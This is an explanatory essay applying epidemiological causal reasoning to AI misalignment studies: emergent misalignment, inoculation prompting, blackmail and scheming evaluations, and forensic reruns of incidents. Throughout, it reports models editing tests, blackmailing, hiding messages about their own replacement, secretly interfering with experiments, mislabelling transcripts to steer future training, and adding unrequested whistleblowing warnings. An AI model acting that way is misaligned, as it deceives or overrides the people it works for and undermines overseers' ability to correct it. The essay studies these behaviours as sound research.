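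Sabotage by an agent is better evidence of a goal than an alarming answer to a question, because sabotage requires the model to choose actions that produce a result. A model that writes about eradicating humans may only be continuing a text in a certain voice. However, the model's misbehaviour depended on the setting. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

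They also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still learned to hack, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared.

### How one sentence changes the lesson

In **inoculation prompting**, developers who have to train on examples of an unwanted behaviour add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for that behaviour, then leave the sentence out when they use the model. Two groups independently found that this often reduces the behaviour in use.

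In a harmless test case, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish. A model trained on these answers would normally learn both traits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, a small Qwen model mostly learned only the capitals. Asked to be concise, it replied in capitalised English 75% of the time, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of this. When the added sentence was about capital letters instead, the model replied in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. The training answers were the same in both cases. The first result was less robust than the second, falling to 35% without the request to be concise.

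They then found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models that learned from insecure code, reward hacking, or statements of odd artistic tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. To check whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect, the researchers tested a placebo on the insecure-code data. The placebo closely resembled a sentence that worked, except that it did not mention errors in the code, and it did not reduce the misalignment.

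In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings and, in most cases, repeated the training at least five times. In one setting, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by returning the expected answer but otherwise failed. When trained with an instruction to write this kind of program, the model learned to hack less and to write correct programs more often. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better than it had been before training. Unrelated instructions, used as a control, did much worse.

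The usual explanation is that the less likely a model was to produce an example, the more training has to change its weights to fit it. A prompt that asks for a malicious answer makes that answer more likely, so the model doesn't need to become more malicious in general to produce it. If this is right, the prompts that best elicit the behaviour before training should also give the best protection. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited any hacking before training, yet they still protected the model. They may have made hacking more likely without making it happen, but the explanation is clearly incomplete. The method is also sensitive to wording. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was.

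Researchers who tried other test questions found misalignment that inoculation and the teaching control had seemed to remove. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" in front of the unrelated questions, and the model with the teaching data gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model did not do this when it was given the same sentence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 and in several inoculated models. The sentence from training or innocent sentences of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring the misalignment back. Misalignment was rarer when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

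Diluting the bad data has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained models on each mixture, using at least three random seeds. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

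So the teaching request changed where the harm from the insecure code appeared, but did not remove it. This makes it harder to infer a goal, because a goal should operate across varied situations, and these models misbehaved mainly in situations that resembled their training. In those situations, though, they misbehaved in ways that went well beyond insecure code or poisonous recipes. It may be best to think of such a model as having a disposition that some prompts activate.

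### Is "the data" one exposure?

If the same insecure code has different effects depending on the request, "training on insecure code" is not a single exposure. Epidemiologists describe this problem using the **consistency assumption**, which is unrelated to Hill's viewpoint of the same name (repeated findings by different investigators). If $Y_{i1}$ is the outcome for person $i$ under the exposure, the assumption is that we observe $Y_{i1}$ when person $i$ is exposed. It fails if people can be exposed in several ways that have different effects, because then $Y_{i1}$ has no single value.

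The standard example is body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman argue that studies of obesity and mortality violate the consistency assumption. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking. Two people could reach the same weight in different ways and have quite different chances of dying. Until we specify how people would change their weight, we can't say how many deaths the change would prevent. We also can't say which confounders to adjust for, since people exercise and smoke for different reasons.

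VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) show in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* what a study estimates in this situation. Let $Y_i(1,k)$ be the outcome for person $i$ under version $k$ of the exposure, and let $p_k$ be the share of exposed people who receive that version. In the simplest case, where nothing about the people affects which version they get, the average outcome among the exposed is

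$$\sum_k p_k\, E[Y(1,k)].$$

This effect is an average over the versions, weighted by how often each occurred. It has a clear causal meaning, but it may not apply where the mix of versions is different. Suppose that training on unexplained insecure code leads to 20% misaligned answers and training on the teaching version leads to none. If half the models in a survey had each kind of training, the average is 10%, which is not the rate for either kind. If nine in ten had the teaching version, the average is 2%, so two surveys could differ by a factor of five even if both were done flawlessly.

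Versions of the exposure can also differ in features other than the request, such as format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of three datasets but changed the format. For example, one model learned to say in conversation that it had a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos, and another learned to write a Python function that returned the same sentence. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

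Li and colleagues explain this by similarity. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training prompts in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to questions that were closer to the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Advice is closer than code to the questions researchers usually ask. On this account, the size of the effect depends on both the training data and the test, and the model has not adopted an evil character. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't explain why the answers to nearby questions are malicious and not merely mistaken.

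The experiment by Rao and colleagues shows how a feature of the data can mislead researchers. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared. Assigning the data at random would not have prevented this mistake, because every copy of the model trained on the good advice was also trained on longer answers. They used only one model, so we don't know how often length matters this much.

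### The case for a vague exposure

Epidemiologists still study obesity. Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, use all nine of Hill's viewpoints to assess whether obesity causes this type of asthma. They conclude that the evidence strongly supports a causal contribution but does not prove it. In the cohort studies they cite, the risk of asthma in general is 1.32 times as high for every additional 5 points of body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height.

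They also have some evidence on whether the way weight changes makes a difference. They count surgery, changes in lifestyle and weight-loss drugs all as experimental support for the causal reading. Another line of evidence is Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who inherited different variants of genes that affect weight. It gives a risk ratio of about 1.05 per point of body mass index. Over 5 points this compounds to

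$$1.05^5 \approx 1.28,$$

which is close to the 1.32 from ordinary cohorts. The studies covered different populations, and genes can affect weight in several ways too, so the agreement is only suggestive. Still, if it mattered enormously for asthma how people came to be heavy, we would not expect the figures to be so similar.

This is a good reply to the strictest reading of Hernán and Taubman. A vague exposure can still be useful if its versions have similar effects, and investigators can check whether they do. Hill's nickel refinery is another case, since "working in the chemical processes" covered many substances and tasks. The figures justified action against the whole exposure, but the owners could not have used them to identify which single substance to remove.

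Researchers have compared different versions of training on insecure code and reward hacking, and the effects differ a great deal. The vague claim that such training can cause broad misalignment is enough reason for a company to look for misalignment, but it is a poor guide to what the company should change. Someone who knew only that claim would try to remove every hack from the training tasks, which may be impossible, and would never think of telling the model that hacks are allowed.

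AI researchers have one advantage over epidemiologists. They can copy a dataset and change only the request, the format or the length, whereas epidemiologists can't make two people obese in ways that differ by a single detail. But a dataset has many features, and it is hard to know which to vary. Rao and colleagues looked at length only after a surprising result.

### The reward as the exposure

The training objective may be a better exposure than the data, because a company can state exactly how it calculates the reward and wants to know what goal that reward produces. But one reward can favour several goals equally.

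Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explain why in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They think of a model as containing many cognitive patterns, where a pattern is anything inside the model that influences its actions. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it leads to earn reward. It acts on behaviour, so patterns that lead to the same behaviour in training do equally well, whatever they would do elsewhere. For the coding model, the main candidates might look like this:

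| What drives the model | In training, when it can't pass a test honestly | In use, when nobody gives a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | Edits the test | Depends on whether it thinks someone is scoring it |
| An unrelated long-term aim | Edits the test, so that training leaves the aim alone | Pursues the aim when it has a chance |
| A collection of narrow habits | Edits the test | Edits tests in familiar settings |
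| Following instructions | Reports that the test is faulty | Reports that the test is faulty |

The first three earn the same reward, so the reward cannot select between them. Only the last one, which the company wanted, earns less.

A toy version of the argument makes its consequences clearer. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the influence of two patterns, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the average reward that each one earns. Suppose that each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its reward. The new ratio is then

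$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{r_1}{r_2}.$$

If two patterns receive equal rewards, the ratio of their influence never changes. A pattern that starts with a ninth of its rival's influence will still have a ninth at the end of training. But if it receives 1% more reward than its rival, then after 500 rounds the ratio has grown by a factor of about 145, and the pattern has about 16 times its rival's influence. Real training does not consist of separate patterns competing like this, but the example shows why a few faulty tests could matter so much, and why the result otherwise depends on what was in the model before training began.

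The selection model also offers an explanation of inoculation in reinforcement learning. When the prompt doesn't permit hacking, a model that follows instructions earns less than one that cheats, so training weakens its tendency to follow instructions. If the prompt permits hacking, a model can hack while following instructions, so both kinds of model earn the full reward and training no longer favours the one that cheats. The reward formula is the same in both cases, but the prompt changes which motives earn reward. The reward, too, is therefore a single exposure only if the prompts are specified with it.

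This explanation is compatible with the one based on surprise, and nobody has shown how much each contributes. Li and colleagues' explanation, based on similarity, does not require the models to have goals. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to put the trained models in situations where the candidate motives lead to different actions, such as those in the last column of the table.

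By comparing copies fine-tuned with different rewards, the company can therefore learn more about how often models edit tests than about their goals, because goals depend on patterns already present in the starting model. If it tried a reward on last year's model, it could not assume that the same reward would give this year's model the same goal, even if both models edited tests equally often after training.

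## What do experiments on prompts and surroundings show?

Changing a prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, and researchers can assign prompts at random, which controls confounding better than almost any method available to epidemiologists. It is harder to tell whether a model's behaviour came from a goal, the wording of the instructions, or the design of the scenario.

### The blackmail experiments

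In 2025, Lynch, Wright and others ran the experiments that made this approach famous. They tested models from several developers in the role of an office assistant. The assistant could learn from the company's emails that the company meant to replace it and that an employee had a secret. Some models used the secret to blackmail the employee. The researchers also ran versions without the threat of replacement, or without a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, to see how much these mattered. Removing one part of a set-up to see what changes is called an **ablation**. Hopman and others have used ablations on other scenarios in which an agent could secretly act against its instructions.

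These results are now partly out of date. *From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up with 22 models from nine developers, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have largely removed blackmail from their latest models' behaviour. That could mean the models lack whatever drove it, or only that they have learned to behave well in scenarios like this one.

The strongest criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A scenario can prompt a model in the same way. According to its own published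 materials, the blackmail experiment ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore showed that models could resort to blackmail, but it provided very little evidence of how often they would.

Summerfield and colleagues also recommend a comparison with conflicting instructions that don't involve shutdown. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two. The models that disabled their shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems had also received conflicting instructions. Running both versions would show whether shutdown has any effect beyond that of the conflict itself. This is good advice, although a model that reliably resolved the conflict by staying on would need more explanation than one that wavered.

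### How a search can create its own result

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, and they changed some around a dozen times before any appeared. This creates a risk of what they call **circular analysis**. A researcher writes a scenario with a threat to the model and revises it until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds that the misbehaviour becomes rarer. But the scenario was tuned with the threat in place, so almost any change might have reduced the misbehaviour.

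Choosing scenarios because the model misbehaves in them can make a goal seem to cause misbehaviour when it has no effect on average. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 scenarios, each with two versions, one that gives the model a goal and one that does not. Every version, with or without the goal, has a 10% chance of containing some accident of wording that makes the model misbehave every time, and otherwise the model never misbehaves. The researcher tests the versions with the goal and keeps the 100 or so scenarios in which the model misbehaves. In these scenarios, it misbehaves 100% of the time with the goal and about 10% of the time without it. Repeating the runs won't reveal the mistake, because each version gives the same result every time. If the researcher had selected scenarios by testing the versions without the goal, the goal would have seemed to prevent misbehaviour.

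Something similar may have affected *SchemeArena*, a recent benchmark by Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026). They generated scenarios in which an agent could scheme, meaning secretly pursue a goal its users did not want. Each prompt included a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it. They kept only the 400 scenarios in which at least one model schemed. They then tested five agents with and without the goal and the hints, and concluded that explicit goals were the strongest driver of scheming.

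The direction of the effect is probably right, since adding a goal sharply raised the rate in all five agents. But the researchers had selected the scenarios because they worked with a goal, so the measured effect is probably too large. The outcome also partly overlapped with the exposure. Ruan and colleagues had their automated judge count reasoning about a long-term or misaligned objective beyond the user's task as one sign of the outcome, and an agent is much more likely to show this sign if its prompt contains such an objective.

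An ablation can also change the form of the misbehaviour rather than its frequency. *Prism*, which presents a system that automates research on AI tests, describes a run on the blackmail scenario with GPT-4.1 in which small changes to the prompt led the model to use more indirect methods. The scenario's own scoring did not count these methods, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the changes made the model safer.

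### Twelve factors, varied at random

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly in response to these criticisms, and it is the closest thing so far to an epidemiological study of model behaviour. They registered their questions and analysis in advance, and later listed where they had departed from the plan. They built 11 environments from six basic scenarios, such as an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive, and independently randomised 12 factors. With a few exceptions, every factor appeared in every environment. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

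Six of the twelve factors were "strategic", meaning they changed what a model with a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving. The researchers admit that this division is a judgement call.

| Factor | What varied | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gave the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans had different aims | Among the largest |
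| Threat | Whether the model faced replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether humans could supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a human would review its actions | Weakly consistent |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Warning | Whether the prompt discouraged unwanted actions | Among the largest |
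| Independence | Whether the prompt encouraged acting alone or consulting | Among the largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How the prompt told the model to think | Not among the largest |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there was | Differed between developers |
| Date | When the scenario took place | No clear pattern |
| Reasoning tag | What label the model put on its reasoning | Very small |

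The date and the reasoning tag work rather like placebos. Neither should matter much, so if changing them had greatly altered the models' behaviour, we would have less reason to trust the other results.

To reduce circularity, the researchers tested each revision of a scenario on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This protection was incomplete because some combinations were more likely than others. The prompt contained a goal in 89% of runs, and misbehaving would have been effective in 85%. Revisions were therefore more likely to suit those conditions, which could exaggerate the fall in misbehaviour when the researchers removed the goal or made misbehaving ineffective. The small effect of efficacy is more convincing as a result, because the likely bias would have made it larger.

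### Odds ratios by hand

If a model misbehaves in a proportion $p$ of runs, the odds of misbehaviour are $p/(1-p)$. At 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b} \times e^{c_1} \times e^{c_2} \times \cdots \times e^{c_{12}}.$$

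Here $e^b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and each $c$ depends on the value of one factor. If changing a factor has an odds ratio of 1.5, it raises a rate of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 7.3% (odds of 1.5 to 19), and a rate of 50% to 60%. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, describes the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts as roughly a factor of 1.5 in the rate. This is a good approximation when the behaviour is rare, but too high when it is common.

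We can work out an odds ratio from the counts they published. In the message-sorting scenario, the assistant could hide a message that the chief executive needed to see. In one version the message recommended discontinuing the assistant, and in another it recommended cancelling a plan to use the assistant more widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the first message in 267 of 1,086 runs and the second in 282 of 1,435. The odds ratio is

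$$\frac{267/819}{282/1153} \approx \frac{0.326}{0.245} \approx 1.33,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.10 to 1.61. So this model was somewhat more likely to hide the message that threatened its existence. For Claude Opus 4.1, the counts were 385 of 1,717 and 327 of 1,459, and the odds ratio is 1.00.

A model that cared mainly about survival should have hidden the first message much more often, and neither model did. But both messages were bad for the assistant, so a model that wanted influence might have hidden either. In one run, Claude Opus 4 dismissed such a message, reasoning that direct messages reached the executive anyway, although according to its prompt he would not normally see anything the assistant dismissed. Similar explanations were not particularly rare. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the model was confused, gave written reasoning that didn't reflect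 the real cause, or was trying to mislead a reader.

### Half strategic, but half of what?

The main result was that strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the models' behaviour. To measure this, the researchers compared how much each group improved the predictions of the regression. Let $S$ be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, $N$ the improvement from the others alone, and $T$ the improvement from all twelve. The strategic share is

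$$\frac{S + (T - N)}{2T}.$$

The formula averages the effect of adding the strategic factors before the others and the effect of adding them after. If $S$ is 60, $N$ is 50 and $T$ is 100, the share is 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%.

This figure depends on which factors the researchers chose. The strategic share would probably have been lower if they had included three more kinds of instruction and dropped the date. It is also a share of only the variation that the regression explained, and the regression left some predictable variation unexplained. Even a fuller regression, with extra factors specific to each environment, captured on average about half of the predictable variation in a few selected combinations of model and environment.

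A better reason to take strategic factors seriously is that the two largest, goal instructions and goal conflicts, had consistent effects. The researchers fitted a separate regression to each combination of model and environment. Of the clear effects they found for these two factors, 92% were in the expected direction, towards more misbehaviour, so the pattern cannot be due to a single model or scenario.

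The size of these effects is much less certain. The most capable models seemed especially sensitive to goal conflict, largely because of one environment in which a user told an assistant to send an email opposing an expensive purchase of computer chips. Without a goal conflict, the latest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the user to confirm first, which the researchers counted as misbehaviour because the matter was urgent. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, although the directions stayed almost the same.

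The benign explanation is plausible here, because a careful human assistant might also check before sending an email that could upset a finished decision. This is one reason why Järviniemi and colleagues write "unsanctioned" and not "misaligned", which would suggest that a model acted on values different from ours. The reason is even clearer in another environment, where models had to review transcripts and recommend against deployment if they found cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, but many models failed to read all the transcripts. Calling every one of these runs misaligned would mean attributing a goal to a model that had not finished the task.

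Even when a goal instruction changes a model's behaviour, that does not show that the model has a goal of its own. One of these instructions told the model to support decisions that maximised business value. A model that then held back an email that might cost the company millions could have been following the instruction, as models normally do. Summerfield and colleagues make the same objection to experiments in which researchers tell a model to underperform on dangerous questions and then find that it does.

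In its general summary, UK AISI says the results support the claim that earlier examples of misbehaviour were partly due to genuine misalignment. The researchers are more cautious in the paper, where they write that their work "does not provide direct evidence on the deeper questions". They had not specified what a model believed about its situation, what it expected its actions to achieve, or which result it was aiming for, so they could not test one account of its decisions against another.

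The paper's conclusion is better supported. The study establishes that goals and conflicts in a prompt change what models do. But salience could produce the same effect, since several paragraphs about a conflict may draw the model's attention to an opportunity it would otherwise have missed. A goal might also act as an effect modifier, but Järviniemi and colleagues only briefly checked for interactions between factors. They tested whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal instruction, as it should if the model were pursuing that goal, and found no significant difference.

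### Do consequences matter?

If a model has a goal, its behavior should depend on whether its action would achieve that goal. The mouse experiment changed how much the animals wanted the result of pressing the lever, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues changed whether the action would bring about the result. In some runs, for example, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so failing to send the email would not keep the information from the recipient.

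Efficacy had only a small effect. The researchers interpret this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and were responding more to prominent features of the story. They also note that a conflict or threat often filled several paragraphs, while the detail that made an action useless might be one calendar entry. A goal-directed model that overlooked the entry would have behaved the same way in both versions.

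A later experiment stated the consequences outright and found much larger effects. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the model being judged had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, a sentence stated that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In a second version, the sentence referred to the "compliant" label instead, and a third version left the sentence out. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in all three versions.

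Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts with the original sentence and in 3.3% with the consequences reversed. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 85.6% of attempts with the original sentence, 16.7% with the reversed one, and 27.8% with no sentence. Reversing the consequences is a better control than removing the sentence, because the original and reversed versions both mention training and draw attention to how developers will use the label. The models evidently responded to what the label would do. This is stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than anything in the larger study, though the goal might be specific to this kind of case.

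These results have two limits. Lynch and colleagues selected transcripts on subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so lower rates in models from other companies do not show that those models are less responsive to consequences. The wrong labels also depended heavily on ambiguity about whether an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance. When the researchers stated clearly that it did, the error rate for Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. However, the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to judge.

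Lynch and colleagues then returned to the looser definition and gave the judges an explicit option to decline. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. When the researchers reversed the consequences, no Claude model did so in more than 3.3% of attempts. Confusion about the definition cannot explain why the errors depended so much on the consequences.

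The two studies are compatible, because a model may respond strongly to a consequence stated in the prompt and hardly at all to one it must infer from a calendar. A researcher who wants to use consequences to test for goals therefore first needs to check that the model has understood them.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

**Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a rival explanation for almost all of these results. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, play the role the scenario seems to call for, or refuse to participate.

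Random assignment does not remove this problem. It prevents suspicion from being a confounder, but the prompt can still cause suspicion. A dramatic conflict between a company and its AI may make a model think the situation is artificial, which may change what it does. The conflict would still have caused the behaviour, but through suspicion rather than a goal.

Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated judge to search for unprompted statements in which a model suggested it might be in a test. These were common only in the Claude 4.5 models, where goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds of such a statement. This effect was smaller than the researchers expected, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. So a factor that barely changes behaviour can still change how artificial a situation seems to a model.

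Summerfield and colleagues object to calling this "awareness". Their objection concerns experiments in which a model classifies a transcript as coming from a test or not, which requires only that it can tell two kinds of text apart. The objection is weaker when a model writes, without being asked, that its own situation looks like a test. But a model can also suspect a test without writing that it does, and researchers who lacked access to its full reasoning would miss this.

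The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that suspicion might reduce misbehaviour. In three environments, between 81% and 91% of the runs the judge examined showed signs of suspicion, and the model misbehaved in less than 1% of runs. In another environment, 46% of the examined runs showed signs of suspicion, and the model misbehaved in 89% of runs. But the environments also differ in many other ways. In epidemiology, the **ecological fallacy** is assuming that an association between groups also holds for the individuals within them. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of suspicion with the other factors held constant, but found that their data did not provide strong evidence.

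Suspicion of being tested can also increase the measured rate of unsanctioned behaviour. In one run, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to review security alerts and pass a serious one on to a human. It recognised the test, said it would not cover up misconduct, and refused to engage with the scenario. It never passed on the alert, so the judge counted the run as unsanctioned behaviour.

The 2026 report by Lynch and colleagues contains a direct comparison within one model. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It said that it might be in a test in 12 of them, and it interfered secretly in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the 8 in which it did not say this. The odds ratio is

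$$\frac{7/5}{4/4} = 1.4,$$

but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 8.5. Suspicion could have made secret interference much rarer, much more common, or had no effect. If the true rates were 58% and 50%, the researchers would need roughly 560 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Lynch and colleagues rightly describe their split as weak evidence either way.

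Even thousands of runs would leave some doubt, because nobody assigned the suspicion at random. When a model examines its surroundings more closely, it might be more likely both to notice the test and to find a way to interfere. Across models, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion most often and carried out all but one of the secret interventions. But this comparison rests almost entirely on Gemini, and the researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on that model.

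A better experiment would vary the signs of a test while leaving the opportunity to misbehave unchanged. The larger study did a little of this by varying the amount of irrelevant material, which modestly affected suspicion in two of the three Claude 4.5 models. *AutoHoney* places opportunities for misbehaviour in real production codebases, which is a more promising approach. If a goal conflict had the same effect there, in models that showed no sign of recognising a test, suspicion would be a much less likely explanation.

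## Can the motive behind one incident be established?

A company that catches its model doing something alarming wants to know why that model did it. It has less use for an estimate, like Järviniemi and colleagues', of how much a goal conflict raises the rate of misbehaviour across many models. Epidemiologists and courts distinguish **general causation**, whether an exposure raises the rate of an outcome, from **specific causation**, whether it produced the outcome in a particular case. Hill's viewpoints are for general causation. A court could use them to decide that work in the nickel refinery causes lung cancer and still not know whether it killed a particular refiner.

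### From a rate to a case

Sometimes the rate gives most of the answer anyway. Between 1948 and 1956, 48 of the refinery's men died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted 10. If that comparison is fair, at least 38 of the 48 would not have died of it in those years without the refinery. For a man picked at random from the 48, the probability that the work was responsible is therefore at least

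$$\frac{48-10}{48} \approx 79\%.$$

For nasal cancer, with 13 deaths against an expected 0.1, the excess is over 99% of the deaths. The true share of lung cancer deaths caused by the work could be higher than the excess, for example if the work also brought forward some deaths that would have happened later in the same period. But the death certificates do not show which men died because of their work at the refinery, and nobody can observe how long any one of them would have lived if he had taken a different job in 1920.

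If someone saved a language model's situation just before the action, an investigator can restore it, change one thing and let the model continue. The result is still a rate, because models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point leads to the action in some reruns and not in others. But this rate is for one model in one situation, which is much closer to the individual case than anything Hill had.

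Many investigators read the transcript instead of rerunning the incident. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier, but it could easily be mistaken for the cause because it is where the money is sent. On Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which step caused a failure, the best methods find the right step only about 14% of the time.

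Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript, however carefully they read it, whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should rerun the agent from a frozen state with only that thing changed, or use a method already checked against such reruns.

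It is hard to save a state completely enough to replay it exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which a tool sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. But the copies differed from the original continuation in 9 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when the tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every difference disappeared. The final score was the same in every condition, and since no model took part, we don't know whether such differences would change a model's behaviour.

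### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

**Model forensics** is the investigation of why a model did something it was caught doing. Much of the work so far comes from Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz and their advisers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. They published several long case studies on the Alignment Forum and a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Model Incrimination*, which sets out a two-step procedure. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to get ideas about what might be driving the behaviour. The investigator then tests these ideas, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again.

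The chain of thought is only a source of hypotheses here, because it does not always reflect what caused the action. A model may mention five reasons when only one made a difference. The evidence comes from the reruns, which are the same kind of ablation that researchers used on the blackmail scenario. But here the aim is to explain one model's behaviour in one situation, so the investigator can keep changing details until few explanations are left. Nobody can look up the true motive to check the answer, so the researchers rely on different experiments supporting the same explanation.

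### The funding email

In one case study, Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The email would go out automatically that afternoon. The company's files included a legal review showing that its largest client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi K2.5 added a warning about this to the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. In other runs, it refused or improved the email without mentioning the surveillance. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle when given the same task.

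When Singh and Kroiz replaced the surveillance with mundane content, whistleblowing fell to zero, so something about the surveillance was responsible. But the review gave the model ethical, legal and financial reasons to speak up, and its reasoning mentioned all of them. The researchers therefore changed the reasons one at a time:

| Change to the prompt or files | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
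| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Legal review finds the company's work lawful | 56% |
| Legal review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several reasons removed together | about 3% |

They conclude that ethical concern about surveillance was the strongest motive and that the others contributed less. The table supports this. It also shows that no single motive explains the behaviour, because the model still blew the whistle in about a third of runs after the main ethical reason was removed.

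These rates also allow a rough answer about a single run. Take one run in which the model did blow the whistle. What is the chance that it would not have done so without the ethical content? Imagine 100 runs, each paired with a run that is the same except that the product tracks vehicles. The model blows the whistle in 65 of the first set and 35 of the second. Even if all 35 belong to pairs in which it also blew the whistle the first time, that leaves 30 runs in which the ethical content made the difference. At the other extreme, none of the 35 do, and it made the difference in all 65. The probability is therefore somewhere between

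$$\frac{30}{65} \approx 46\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{65}{65} = 100\%.$$

The lower figure is right if the ethical content never prevented whistleblowing. But it may sometimes have done so, because a model with a strong ethical objection could refuse the task instead of adding a warning. So even a large, well-measured effect leaves a lot of doubt about the individual case.

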